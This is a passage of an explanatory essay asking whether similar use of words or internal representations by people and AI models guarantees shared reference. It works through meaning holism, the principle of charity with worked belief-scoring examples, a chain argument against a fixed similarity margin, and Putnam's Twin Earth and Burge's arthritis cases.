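# Does Similar Use Guarantee Shared Reference Between Minds and Machines?

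## Use, content, reference, and what the question asks

Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing, kind or property it picks out. The name "Barack Obama" refers to a particular man, and the word "cat" refers to a kind of animal. Words are the usual examples, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) says that concepts, mental maps and pictures can refer too, and researchers now ask whether patterns of activity inside artificial neural networks can. A long tradition in philosophy holds that a representation gets its meaning from how someone uses it. But no two people use a word exactly alike, and a person and a machine presumably differ much more. The question is whether similar use still gives their representations the same reference.

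In an invented example, Ana, Ben and a model that learned from captioned pictures each sort the same 200 photographs into cats and everything else. They agree on 194. Only Ana counts two lions as cats. Only Ben includes a civet, a vaguely catlike animal from another family, in a badly lit photograph. Only the model includes a plush toy and a bronze statue. They also disagree about the last picture, which shows a cross between a house cat and a serval.

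### Reference, extension and content

The extension of a general term or category is the set of all things it correctly applies to. "Correctly" matters because the six disagreements look alike in a table of results but may have different causes. Ben would stop counting the civet if he saw it in daylight, so he made a mistake, and the civet was never in the extension of his word. Ana knows what a lion is and counts it anyway, which suggests that her word has a wider extension than Ben's. For the hybrid, there may be no correct answer. *Vagueness and Communication* illustrates this with colours. Ripe red apples fall into the extension of "red" and oranges do not, but for some shades in between, nothing settles whether they count as red.

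Reference can also be finer than extension. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, then "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" apply to the same animals but pick out different properties. A stricter test is whether two terms would apply to the same things however the world had turned out. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, gives the example of herself and her dog's vet. Both can tell dogs from other animals, but the vet can draw distinctions and answer questions that Haslanger cannot. On Haslanger's account, they still share one concept, with the same extension in every possible world. She takes this as given, and whether similarity of use could explain it is a separate question.

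Content is what a representation says or stands for, and it determines whether the representation is correct or mistaken. On most accounts, two representations can share a referent but differ in content. For example, someone may believe that Superman flies but deny that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man. Richard (2020), in *Is Reference Essential to Meaning?*, reports that most linguists and philosophers think meaning determines reference, so that a difference in reference brings a difference in meaning, but he disagrees. Whether or not he is right, Ana and Ben could refer to the same animals without meaning exactly the same thing by "cat".

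### What counts as use

People who study brains, machines and language mean different things by "use". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four aspects of it. They start from an internal state, a pattern of activity in a brain or a network that may or may not count as a representation.

- The state carries information about something if it depends on it statistically. This is a low bar. By this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement.
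- The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. A rat looking for food in a maze has no need of the texture of the walls, until it tries to climb out.
- The information is in a usable format if later stages of processing can get at it. The output of the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but in a tangled form that the brain has to work on further. Researchers often test for a usable format with a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the activities and compares it with a threshold.
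- The system actually uses the state if the state makes a causal difference to what happens next. A state can hold useful information in a convenient format and do nothing at all.

Suppose a state in the model rises whenever a photograph shows a cat. It carries information about cats, but very likely also about whiskers, sofas, and the chance that a caption contains the word "cat". Baker and colleagues make the same point about cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a scrap of texture, and correlation alone gives no reason to choose one of these over the others. Information alone also doesn't explain error. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual field reaches to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system carries as much information about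 its position as anyone else's.

Causal facts help narrow down what a state represents, but they don't always settle it. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, but, as Baker and colleagues note, they still dispute whether the state there represents something like "frog food" or "small moving object".

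Philosophers usually mean something wider by "use". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), use theories typically identify the use of a word with all the beliefs a speaker could express with it, or with all the inferences it enters into. This breadth leads to meaning holism, the view that the meaning of each term depends on its relations to all the others. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds perception and decision-making, and also includes what a thought would have led to if the stimuli had been different. On that understanding, the 200 photographs are only a sample of use. Ana and the model could agree on every one of them and still use "cat" differently, if they would disagree about pictures that nobody showed them.

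A representation's use can be defined to include or exclude the world outside the system. Block distinguishes "short-arm" roles, which stop at the skin, from "long-arm" roles, which extend to things in the surroundings, and the same division applies to machines. Internal use covers what causes a representation at the system's boundary (light on the eye, pixels at the input), how it relates to the system's other representations, and what it causes the system to do. World-involving use adds the things the system deals with, the history of the representation and the community that shares it. Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, defends the wider notion and counts relations to things in the past and future as part of a concept's role. The community matters because people refer to things they have never met. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives the example of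 Napoleon, whom a speaker today can refer to because the language carries traces of earlier dealings with him.

For a few representations, internal use seems to be enough to determine reference. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, presents the standard treatment of "and", on which a symbol picks out conjunction if accepting both P and Q leads to accepting "P and Q", and accepting "P and Q" leads to accepting each of them. Externalists, who think that reference depends partly on facts outside the individual, disagree with their opponents about whether anything like this could hold for "cat".

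### The sufficiency thesis

The sufficiency thesis is the claim that if two systems use their representations similarly enough, the representations refer to the same things. Spelled out:

> For each representation in a given class, there is a margin greater than zero such that any other representation in the class has the same reference if the two differ in use by less than that margin.

The thesis that similar use guarantees shared reference is plausible, if at all, only for general terms and categories such as cat or chair. If Ana and Ben each say "I am ill", they follow the same rule for "I" but refer to different people.

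The margin has to be greater than zero, because otherwise the claim reduces to a more familiar one. *Semantic supervenience* (2021) describes as near orthodoxy the view that no two possible worlds could match in every non-semantic respect and differ in what words mean. Hattiangadi (2017) formulates a version for two individuals and then disputes it. Both versions concern perfect duplicates, which Ana and Ben are not, so someone could fully accept supervenience and still think that the small differences between them change what "cat" refers to.

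The thesis that similar use guarantees shared reference has two versions, one about internal use and one about world-involving use. The internal version is bold. The world-involving version is easier to accept, but it can become trivial. If a causal connection to actual cats already counts as part of the use, then "similar use" already includes shared reference. A defender of the thesis should therefore choose a measure of similarity that doesn't rely on knowing beforehand what the representations refer to.

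Small differences also add up. A long row of speakers could begin with Ana and end with someone who uses "cat" exactly as Ana uses "dog", with each speaker differing only minutely from the next. If every pair of neighbours referred to the same thing by "cat", the speakers at the two ends would too, which nobody believes. Reference must therefore change somewhere along the row, so the thesis cannot hold for every conceivable use of a word. A defender has to restrict it to uses that are far from any point where reference changes, and then argue that ordinary uses of "cat" are among them.

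Semantic plasticity, the direct rival to the thesis, goes further. Domosławski (2022) examines this conjecture, which holds that even the tiniest changes in usage produce tiny shifts in meaning. His motivation for it is close to the row of speakers, since large changes in usage shift meaning and any large change breaks down into small ones. By itself, the row shows only that at least one step changes reference, whereas plasticity requires every step to shift meaning. *Semantic Plasticity and Speech Reports* (2014) adds support with the premise that most meanings belong to large families of close variants, none much more apt than the rest. For example, one candidate meaning for "cat" includes the serval hybrid and another excludes it, and it is hard to see why usage should favour either. If reference shifts in this way, Ana and Ben may never refer to exactly the same set of animals. They could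 still refer to nearly the same set, which might be enough for some purposes.

Two weaker claims are easy to confuse with the thesis. One is that similar use is evidence of shared reference, which can be true even if similar use sometimes occurs without shared reference. The strength of that evidence depends on how often similar use would occur even if reference differed, and that rate may not be the same for two people as for a person and a model. It also depends on which similarity researchers measure. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that ratings of meaning from language models and from people accounted about equally well for the brain activity that speakers and listeners share. But models and people differed in how the dimensions behind that match were organised. A researcher who looked only at the overall fit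 would have missed this difference.

The other claim is that similar use is enough for practical coordination. If Ben asks Ana to let the cat out, and there is one cat in the house, it makes no difference whether she counts lions as cats. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people and an AI model solved puzzles together while sharing only a small vocabulary for the pieces. Such success shows that the parties' uses fit together well enough for the task, but their words may still have different extensions.

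Whether two systems share a referent is a separate question from whether either has a determinate one. Two frogs with the same wiring and diet presumably represent the same thing when they snap, even if nothing settles whether that thing is food or small moving objects. Ana and Ben may be in the opposite position about lions, with definite but different extensions. Some people doubt that language models have any reference to compare. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split roughly evenly over whether training only on text could give a model any real understanding of language. Understanding may not be the same as reference, but doubts about the two overlap.

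### Representations as points in a space

Comparing a brain with a network requires a common form of description, usually a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Each number gives the activity of one unit, such as an artificial neuron or a small volume of tissue in a brain scan. A list of *n* numbers defines a point in *n*-dimensional space, so the state that one photograph produces is a point, and 200 photographs produce a cloud of 200 points. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, illustrate this with a language model, where the vectors for "cat" and "kitten" lie close together and the vector for "truck" lies further away.

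Two invented systems with two units each show what such a description preserves.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| kitten | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| truck | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) |

The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. In System A, cat and kitten are √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 apart, and cat and truck are √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 apart. System B has exactly the same distances, but comparing the raw coordinates would pair A's cat with B's truck. Something similar happens in practice. Ramidi and Scharp point out that if engineers train the same algorithm twice on the same data from random starting points, the two vectors for "cat" point in different directions, but the relations among the vectors remain. For this reason, researchers mostly compare the pattern of distances within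 each system, called its representational geometry.

Sorting photographs into cats and non-cats amounts to drawing a boundary through the cloud. With a linear decoder, this boundary is flat. The serval hybrid would probably lie close to it. Researchers call a single direction or unit in a model's activity a feature when they treat it as representing something.

### Which evidence bears on what

The sufficiency thesis is a conditional, and different kinds of work bear on different parts of it. Thought experiments test the link between similar use and shared reference. One convincing case in which use matches closely but reference differs would refute the thesis for that notion of use, even if such cases were rare in real life. Formal results bear on the same link because they concern how far a pattern of relations alone can fix what its elements stand for, which matters most for the internal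 version.

Measurement bears on the "if" part. Studies of how people judge and describe things show how similarly people use ordinary words, and so whether Ana and Ben are a typical pair. Comparisons of geometry extend this to brains and models. But Baker and colleagues point out that most tools for comparing representations across systems detect what information is present and in what format, without checking whether the system uses it. An exception is "stitching", in which researchers feed one network's activity into the later layers of another and see how well the second network still performs. Researchers also try to match two sets of concepts using only the distances within each set, with no known pairs to start from, to test whether each concept's position is distinctive enough to identify it.

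Tests of individual features come closest to measuring extension, because they show which things a state responds to and, if researchers also alter the state, how it affects the output. They would quickly show that the model's state responds to the plush toy and the bronze statue. Those responses could be errors about cats or correct responses to a broader category, such as cat-shaped things. Which they are depends on the state's content, and a list of its responses is not enough to determine that content.

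## Arguments that similar use keeps reference fixed

People's use of a word changes all the time, so anyone who ties meaning to use has to say what happens to meaning when use changes. *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* (Jackman 1999) gives the example of Peter and Mary, who both accept that elephants are big animals, though only Peter believes that elephants are afraid of mice. If everything a person believes about elephants helps determine what they mean by "elephant", then Peter and Mary seem to mean different things by it. Most philosophers think the two are still talking about the same animals. They have explained this in two different ways, which are easy to confuse.

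### How holism seems to make meaning unstable

Since Quine attacked the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact in 1951, philosophers have struggled to find a principled way to tell which of a word's connections belong to its meaning. "Elephants are animals" seems to be part of what the word means, for example, while "elephants are afraid of mice" seems to be only a belief about the animal. If some connections contribute to a word's meaning and nothing separates them from the rest, then presumably they all contribute. These connections quickly lead to distant topics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a path from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia".

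Holism is the claim that meanings are interdependent. Instability is the stronger claim that every change of belief changes the meaning of every term. It follows from holism only if the function from facts about use to meanings is one-to-one, so that any difference in use produces a difference in meaning. Holists who identify a word's meaning with the whole of its use have to accept this assumption, because for them a different use is a different meaning.

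If the meaning of a person's words depends on all of that person's beliefs, much of ordinary life becomes hard to describe. If Peter accepts a sentence about mice that Mary rejects, they mean different things by it, so there is no single claim that he thinks true and she thinks false, and they don't disagree. If Peter later rejects the sentence, he hasn't changed his mind, because the sentence now has a new meaning. People could understand each other fully only if they already shared all their beliefs, and then they would have nothing to tell each other. Even a simple deduction would fail, because its conclusion is a new belief that changes the meanings of the words, so the conclusion no longer follows from the premises as the thinker first understood them.

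Most philosophers take these results as a reason to reject instability, but Block (1995), in *An Argument for Holism*, argues that it holds for narrow content. This is content that depends only on what is inside a person's head, and so varies with internal use. In his example, the twins Bruce and Walter live in different parts of an imaginary country. "Grug" means beer in Bruce's part and whiskey in Walter's. At ten, the boys are alike in every relevant respect and know only basic facts about grug, such as that it is a brownish liquid that makes grown-ups act funny. The word therefore has the same narrow content for both of them.

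By twelve, each boy has learned about both drinks and both dialects. Bruce now has a home word "grug" and a foreign word "grug". He takes them to stand for different drinks, so they differ in narrow content. His foreign word matches Walter's home word, since the boys have the same beliefs about whiskey. The boys' home words therefore now differ. Those words had the same narrow content at ten, so at least one has changed, and the case gives no reason to think it was one boy's rather than the other's. In between, the boys only learned ordinary facts, such as that beer is cheap and comes in small cans. Block remarks that reading a newspaper could cause such a change in one sitting.

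The argument assumes that words can be compared between two people in the same way as within one person. The philosopher Hartry Field, who had devised a similar argument, rejects that premise, and Block concedes that holism is much less troubling without it. But even if the argument succeeds, narrow content can apparently change a lot while reference stays the same, since Bruce's home word refers to beer both when he is ten and when he is twelve.

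### Replacing sameness with similarity

One reply to instability is that Peter and Mary mean slightly different things by "elephant" but can communicate because their meanings are similar. Brigandt (2004), in *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change*, notes that Harman and Block, whom critics often treat as radical holists, both wanted to replace sameness of meaning with similarity of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many later defenders of this view, including Pollock (2020), Churchland, who compares concepts by their positions in a space, and Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, who use the distribution of words in large bodies of text.

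Similar use doesn't explain shared reference, though it may explain why conversation goes well. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, point out that expressions with the same meaning apply to the same things, but expressions with merely similar meanings need not, and usually don't. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is rather like being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. Loosening the notion of truth doesn't help, because it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats, although dogs are similar to cats.

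Fodor and Lepore also observe that the proposals they know of keep the ordinary notion of extension. Someone who appeals to similar meanings could then say that Peter's and Mary's meanings differ slightly while their extensions are exactly the same. But that is the sufficiency thesis, and they would be assuming it without giving a reason. They could instead say that the extensions are merely similar too. Fodor and Lepore doubt that anyone can define similarity between extensions, because sets can resemble each other without sharing a member, as the sets of male and female college seniors do. For questions about reference, though, overlap seems the natural measure, and by that measure Ana's and Ben's extensions for "cat" are very close but not the same.

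Their best-known objection is that similarity of content presupposes some identical content. The obvious explanation of why Peter and Mary have similar concepts of an elephant is that they share most of their beliefs about elephants, such as that elephants are mammals and eat plants. This explanation requires them to mean the same thing by "mammal" and "plant", which a holist who accepts instability has to deny.

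Treating concepts as points in a space doesn't remove the difficulty, because two points can be compared only if they have coordinates on the same dimensions. In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska has a coordinate that the second person's lacks, and the geometry doesn't determine how much this matters. People can also agree on the dimensions but weight them differently. Two people might both rate philosophers and engineers on how well read they are, but one thinks this matters for philosophers and the other thinks it matters for engineers.

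Matching concepts by counting overlaps can even pair the wrong ones. *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence, 1998) discusses Eric Lormand's proposal that a concept has many meanings, one for each rough test a person uses to apply it. Two children, Larry and Moe, could then share some meanings of "bird" without sharing all. But suppose Larry wrongly believes that birds croak and that Susie is afraid of them, while Moe believes both things about frogs. Larry's "bird" might then have more in common with Moe's "frog" than with Moe's "bird".

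Margolis and Laurence add that the tests are no more stable than the concept. For example, one of Larry's tests for birds is whether Mommy calls something a bird. If he learns something new about feathers, the change spreads from "feather" to "bird", then to "animal", "human" and "mommy", so the test changes too, because it depends on "mommy".

Some holists try to start from perception. If two people's senses work alike, we can compare their concepts by the perceptual representations each connects to, without first settling what any word means. Fodor and Lepore grant that a space with only sensory dimensions would solve the problem of choosing dimensions, but they find the underlying view that all concepts are built from sensory ones deeply implausible. The approach seems more promising for "elephant" than for "mortgage", and it offers little help in comparing a person with a system that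 has different senses or none.

### People whose beliefs barely overlap

People who refer to the same thing often use its name very differently, and even a perfect measure of similarity wouldn't change that. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has never been to Omaha may know only that it is a city somewhere in the middle of the United States, while someone who grew up there knows its streets, schools and weather. Their beliefs about the city have little in common, but both refer to Omaha. Similarity therefore can't be the general explanation of why people share reference. The example doesn't refute the sufficiency thesis, though, because that thesis concerns only pairs whose use is similar.

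Two-factor theories explain this case by dividing meaning into a narrow factor and a wide one. The narrow factor is something like the role a word plays in a person's thinking, and it can be as holistic and personal as one likes. The wide factor is reference and truth conditions (the circumstances in which a sentence is true). The visitor and the native differ enormously in the narrow factor but share the wide one, so they can still disagree about whether Omaha is a pleasant city.

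The narrow factor also helps explain cases where people don't realise that two names, such as "Superman" and "Clark Kent", have one bearer. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, recounts Kripke's story of Pierre, who learned as a child in Paris that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London and says that "London" is not pretty, without realising that it is the same city. Bilgrami thinks that explaining this requires a second kind of content only on a purely causal account of reference, such as Fodor's. He prefers a single notion of content that is externalist throughout. On either view, Pierre uses the two names very differently, and both refer to London.

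A two-factor theory has to explain how its factors are connected. Fodor and Lepore have asked why a word couldn't have the narrow meaning of "water" and refer to the number four. If nothing rules this out, a word's role in someone's thinking doesn't constrain its reference. Margolis and Laurence similarly argue that all the stability in such a theory comes from the factor that isn't holistic. If a causal link to the city fixes the reference of "Omaha" by itself, the visitor and the native share a referent however little their internal uses have in common, so similar use plays no part in fixing what they refer to.

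Contextual theories reduce the number of beliefs that have to be compared. On Bilgrami's 1992 view, only the beliefs relevant to a particular conversation count towards what a word means in it. When a host offers sugar with the coffee, the relevant beliefs are about how sugar looks and its sweet taste, and nearly everyone shares them. Likewise, two people booking a flight to Omaha need to share very few beliefs about the place.

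This works less well when the conversation is about the point on which people differ. If Peter and Mary are arguing about elephants and mice, the belief about mice is relevant, but they don't share it. Bilgrami counts only what both parties accept. But if Peter is in charge of keeping an elephant calm, his behaviour depends on the belief that this leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a worry about shared mistakes. If both speakers believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and the belief is relevant to their discussion, the theory seems to make it true for them, even though much of the world's sugar comes from beets. An account of reference has to allow for two people sharing a false belief.

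### Many uses, one reference

Jackman has a simpler reply to instability. He rejects the assumption that the function from use to meaning is one-to-one. A student's final letter grade depends on every exam, quiz and homework mark, but two students with quite different marks can get the same grade, and a better mark on one quiz usually doesn't change the grade. Similarly, all of Peter's beliefs about elephants could help determine what he refers to, even though changing one of them rarely changes the reference.

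Many-one determination is the view that many different patterns of use yield the same reference. Jackman, in *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, credits Peter Pagin with making the point in 1997. Jackman separates two questions that critics of holism tend to conflate: what "cow" means, which may be as simple as the set of cows, and why it has that meaning, which may involve everything the speaker believes. A holist about the second question doesn't have to identify meaning with a web of beliefs, so a change in beliefs need not change the meaning.

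The similarity theorist says that Peter and Mary mean nearly the same thing. On Jackman's view, they can mean exactly the same thing even if their beliefs differ a great deal. Jackman's claim is better suited to explaining shared reference, but it doesn't establish the sufficiency thesis. Suppose a B runs from 80 to 89 marks. Students with 81 and 89 get the same grade, while students with 89 and 90 get different ones. Grading is a many-one function, which can give different inputs the same output but can also give nearly identical inputs different outputs. Whether similar speakers share a referent therefore depends on whether a cut-off falls between them.

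Many-one determination also gives Jackman an answer to the objection that similarity presupposes identity. Once each speaker's beliefs have truth conditions, two beliefs count as the same if they are true in the same circumstances, and two people's conceptions of elephants are similar to the extent that they share beliefs that are the same in this sense. The holist can then say what Peter and Mary share without begging the question. But this measure takes reference as given, so it would be circular to infer from it that Peter and Mary refer to the same animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* adds that, on such a measure, a person and an inner duplicate whose "water" refers to a different liquid would not have similar meanings for the word at all.

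### Choosing the referent that makes beliefs true

Comparing beliefs with homework marks helps only if someone can say how the "grade" is calculated. Jackman adopts N. L. Wilson's principle of charity, which assigns to a speaker's words whatever referents make most of the speaker's beliefs true. Donald Davidson made a version of this principle central to his account of how to interpret a stranger's language. On this principle, reference depends partly on the world, because whether beliefs about elephants are true depends on what elephants are like.

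Suppose Peter expresses ten beliefs with the word "elephant", and the word must refer either to elephants or to rhinoceroses.

- Six of his beliefs are true on either assignment: that elephants are large, are mammals, have four legs, eat plants, have thick skin, and live in Africa among other places.
- Three are true only if the word refers to elephants: that they have trunks, that people hunt them for ivory, and that Hannibal took some across the Alps.
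- One, that they are afraid of mice, is false of both animals (let us assume).

Nine of Peter's ten beliefs are true of elephants and six are true of rhinoceroses, so his word refers to elephants. Other speakers can differ from him by believing the opposite of some of these beliefs.

| Speaker | Beliefs shared with Peter | True if elephants | True if rhinoceroses | Referent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
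| Peter | 10 | 9 | 6 | elephants |
| Mary, who reverses the belief about mice | 9 | 10 | 7 | elephants |
| Someone who reverses the belief about trunks | 9 | 8 | 7 | elephants |
| Someone who reverses the beliefs about trunks and ivory | 8 | 7 | 8 | rhinoceroses |
| Someone who reverses everything except trunks, ivory and Hannibal | 3 | 4 | 1 | elephants |

Both candidates make the same six beliefs true and the same one false. Reversing any of these seven changes both scores equally, so elephants stay three ahead however many are reversed. Reversing a belief that separates the candidates moves a point from elephants to rhinoceroses. One such reversal cuts the elephants' lead from three to one, at eight to seven, and a second puts rhinoceroses ahead by the same score.

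As a result, the number of beliefs two people share is a poor guide to whether they share a referent. The person in the last row shares three of Peter's ten beliefs and refers to the same animals as he does, while another shares eight and refers to different ones. With beliefs as odd as those in the last row, some third candidate might fit better than either animal, so the example has limits. Comparing how well candidates fit also shows why everyday changes of belief are so unlikely to change what someone refers to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone stops believing that their favourite mug is in the kitchen and comes to believe that it is in the study. It is hard to imagine a rival set of objects that would fit their beliefs better because of this change.

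Jackman recognises that simply counting true beliefs is too crude. Someone who regularly takes salamanders for lizards has many beliefs of the form "this is a lizard" that would be true if "lizard" covered salamanders too, so a simple count might favour that assignment. Jackman replies that the principle should give more weight to beliefs that are central to a person's thinking. The speaker also believes that all lizards are reptiles, and assumes that they mean by "lizard" what zoologists mean. Extending the word to salamanders, which are amphibians, would make both of these central beliefs false, and this outweighs making the mistaken identifications true.

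Suppose the beliefs in the elephant example are weighted, so that the belief about trunks counts for five and the others for one each. Elephants now lead rhinoceroses by 13 to 6. Reversing the beliefs about ivory and Hannibal only reduces this lead to 11 to 8, but reversing the belief about trunks alone puts rhinoceroses ahead by 11 to 8. So weighting makes reference less sensitive to changes in someone's peripheral beliefs and more sensitive to changes in their central ones.

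Suppose instead that each belief in the list has a weight of one, and that Peter also believes he means by "elephant" what other speakers mean. This eleventh belief has a weight of five. If other speakers refer to elephants, it is true when Peter's word is assigned to elephants and false on the rival assignment. Elephants then score 11 and the rival scores 9, even if Peter reverses all three of the beliefs that separate the animals. People do seem to have such a belief, which would explain how someone so badly informed could still be talking about elephants. But the belief favors elephants only because other speakers already refer to them, so it can't explain how the whole community came to do so in the first place.

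The example also holds the rest of Peter's language fixed. In a real case, whether it is true that elephants eat plants depends on what "plants" refers to, so an interpreter has to choose referents for all the words together. If someone believes that nothing is both brown and ochre, moving the boundary of "ochre" may require moving the boundary of "brown" too. Jackman regards his theory as still holistic in this sense. This dependence between words makes the scores much harder to compute, and a belief that looks irrelevant to elephants may have some bearing on them.

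### Why no fixed margin of similarity is enough

The row of speakers that leads from "cat" to "dog" has already ruled out a margin that works for every conceivable use. Some notation shows how general the problem is. Write *d(u, v)* for the amount by which two uses of a word differ, and *R(u)* for what the word refers to when someone uses it in way *u*. With a fixed margin *ε*, the sufficiency thesis becomes the claim that, for all uses *u* and *v*,

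> if *d(u, v)* < *ε*, then *R(u)* = *R(v)*.

If each use in a series *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ differs from the next by less than *ε*, then by the thesis *R(u*₀*)* = *R(u*₁*)*, *R(u*₁*)* = *R(u*₂*)*, and so on. Sameness of reference is transitive, so *R(u*₀*)* = *R(u*ₙ*)*. But *u*₀ and *u*ₙ may have almost nothing in common, because similarity isn't transitive. Any two uses joined by a chain of small steps would therefore have the same reference, whatever the word and however the differences are measured.

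Making *ε* smaller doesn't help the thesis as long as there are enough speakers in between, and neither does appealing to vagueness. If the ends of the row differ in reference, reference can't stay the same at every step, even if there is no definite point at which "cat" stops referring to cats. In the elephant example, the referent changes between the speaker who denies that elephants have trunks and the speaker who also denies that people hunt them for ivory, although the two differ in only one belief.

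If charity is the theory of reference, we can calculate how far a use must be from such a boundary to be safe. Reversing a belief of weight *w* reduces the leading candidate's margin over a rival by at most 2*w*. If the margin over the nearest rival is *M*, reference can't change as long as the reversed beliefs weigh less than *M*/2 in total. In the unweighted example, Peter's leading candidate is ahead by three, so he can reverse any one belief without changing what he refers to. The safe distance might be much greater for another speaker, and it would be close to zero for someone whose candidates are nearly tied.

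A fixed margin could also hold for the uses people actually have, even though it fails when all possible uses are included. A chain needs someone at every step, and probably nobody uses "cat" in a way that is halfway between the normal uses of "cat" and "dog". If actual uses fall into clusters separated by gaps wider than the margin, no chain of small steps connects one cluster to another. Whether they do is an empirical question. Even if they do, a boundary in reference could still run through a cluster, so clustering alone doesn't guarantee that the margin holds.

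The remaining question is what sets the boundaries. Under charity, this depends partly on which candidate referents exist. No series of animals lies between elephants and rhinoceroses, so Peter's word can't drift gradually from one to the other. This assumes that only such natural groupings are eligible as referents. If any set of objects is eligible, then so is the set of all elephants except one that nobody has ever thought about, and it makes nearly all of Peter's beliefs true. His more general beliefs, such as that the offspring of elephants are elephants, count against this set, but it is not obvious that they could exclude every set of this kind. David Lewis's solution was that some groupings are objectively better candidates than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers consider this strong form of realism a drawback in itself.

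Brigandt gives a different answer for concepts, holding that two people share one if the total roles of their terms are sufficiently similar. He compares the boundary between concepts to the one between dialects. Speech varies from person to person in rough clusters, and linguists decide which clusters to call dialects according to what they want to study. Early geneticists, for example, disagreed about what genes were made of. A philosopher contrasting them all with molecular biologists can credit them with one concept of the gene, but a historian explaining why they ran different experiments needs to distinguish several. Brigandt accepts that one geneticist's word can therefore correspond to two concepts at once.

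This is much harder to believe about reference. Whether a geneticist in 1920 was referring to stretches of DNA presumably doesn't depend on what a historian wants to explain a century later. Brigandt himself allows that the earlier concept may refer to the same material that molecular biology investigates, even though it doesn't describe that material. So two different concepts can still refer to the same thing.

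Reference can also shift from one occasion to the next. Brigandt cites Philip Kitcher's study of the chemist Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Phlogiston does not exist, so when Priestley used the word to describe combustion, he often referred to nothing. But when he reported how it felt to breathe "dephlogisticated air", he was referring to oxygen, because that was the gas he had breathed. His theory was the same on both occasions, so comparing his theoretical beliefs would not have revealed the difference in reference, which came from his contact with the gas.

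## Thought experiments on history and community, and the case of language models

Priestley sometimes referred to oxygen because he had breathed it, even though his theory had no place for it. Externalists think that such cases are common, and that the dealings with the world that explain them may not affect how a speaker thinks. Their best-known evidence comes from thought experiments that hold a person's internal use fixed and change something outside the person.

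### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, describes a planet almost exactly like Earth. Its inhabitants speak English, but the liquid that fills their lakes and falls as rain is a different substance from water, with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. The two liquids are indistinguishable at normal temperatures and pressures. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets, and would change their minds once they discovered what the liquid was.

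Putnam sets the relevant version in about 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth. They have the same thoughts, feelings and inner monologue, and each has the same beliefs about the stuff he calls "water". Putnam claims that "water" nevertheless applied to H₂O when Oscar₁ used it and to XYZ when Oscar₂ did, just as it did on their respective planets in 1950.

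Putnam argues that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, against the objection that the word covered both liquids until chemists narrowed it. On his account, someone who explains the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water" means that something is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. The explanation works only if the glass contains the same liquid as most of what the community calls "water", so it fails if the glass holds gin. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a lot of research, so someone from Earth who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

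Putnam concludes that "water" resembles "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. The sufficiency thesis already needs an exception for "I", and if Putnam is right, it needs a similar one for "water".

Suppose *d* measures differences in internal use. For the two Oscars, *d(u, v)* = 0 but *R(u)* ≠ *R(v)*, so the internal version of the thesis fails however small we make the positive margin. This is a worse problem than the row of speakers leading from "cat" to "dog", which still allowed a thesis restricted to ordinary uses. That restriction doesn't help here, because Oscar₁'s use of "water" is as ordinary as any.

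The Oscars couldn't be exact duplicates, because human bodies contain a lot of water. Putnam says his stories don't depend on exact duplicates, and another of them avoids the problem. In that story, people on Twin Earth make pots and pans from molybdenum, which they call "aluminum", and only a metallurgist could tell these pots from ours. Two people who know nothing about metals, one on each planet, could then think about their pots in the same way but refer to different metals.

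### Deference and the community

Other cases keep the physical surroundings the same. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" refers to elms and "beech" to beeches. He explains this by a division of linguistic labour. Many people wear or sell gold, but only some of them can test whether a ring is really gold, and the others rely on them. The knowledge that fixes the extension of "gold" belongs to the community as a whole. Putnam thinks some words, such as "chair", involve no such division of labour.

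*Semantic Deference Versus Semantic Coordination* (Schroeter and Schroeter, 2016) recounts Tyler Burge's 1979 example of Bert, who believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh. It can't, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, and Bert would accept that correction from his doctor or a dictionary. This suggests that his earlier thoughts were about arthritis and that some of them were false. If Bert's body and inner life were exactly the same, but his community also applied "arthritis" to certain ailments of the thigh, he would have a concept that Schroeter and Schroeter call "tharthritis". What he said about his thigh might well be true.

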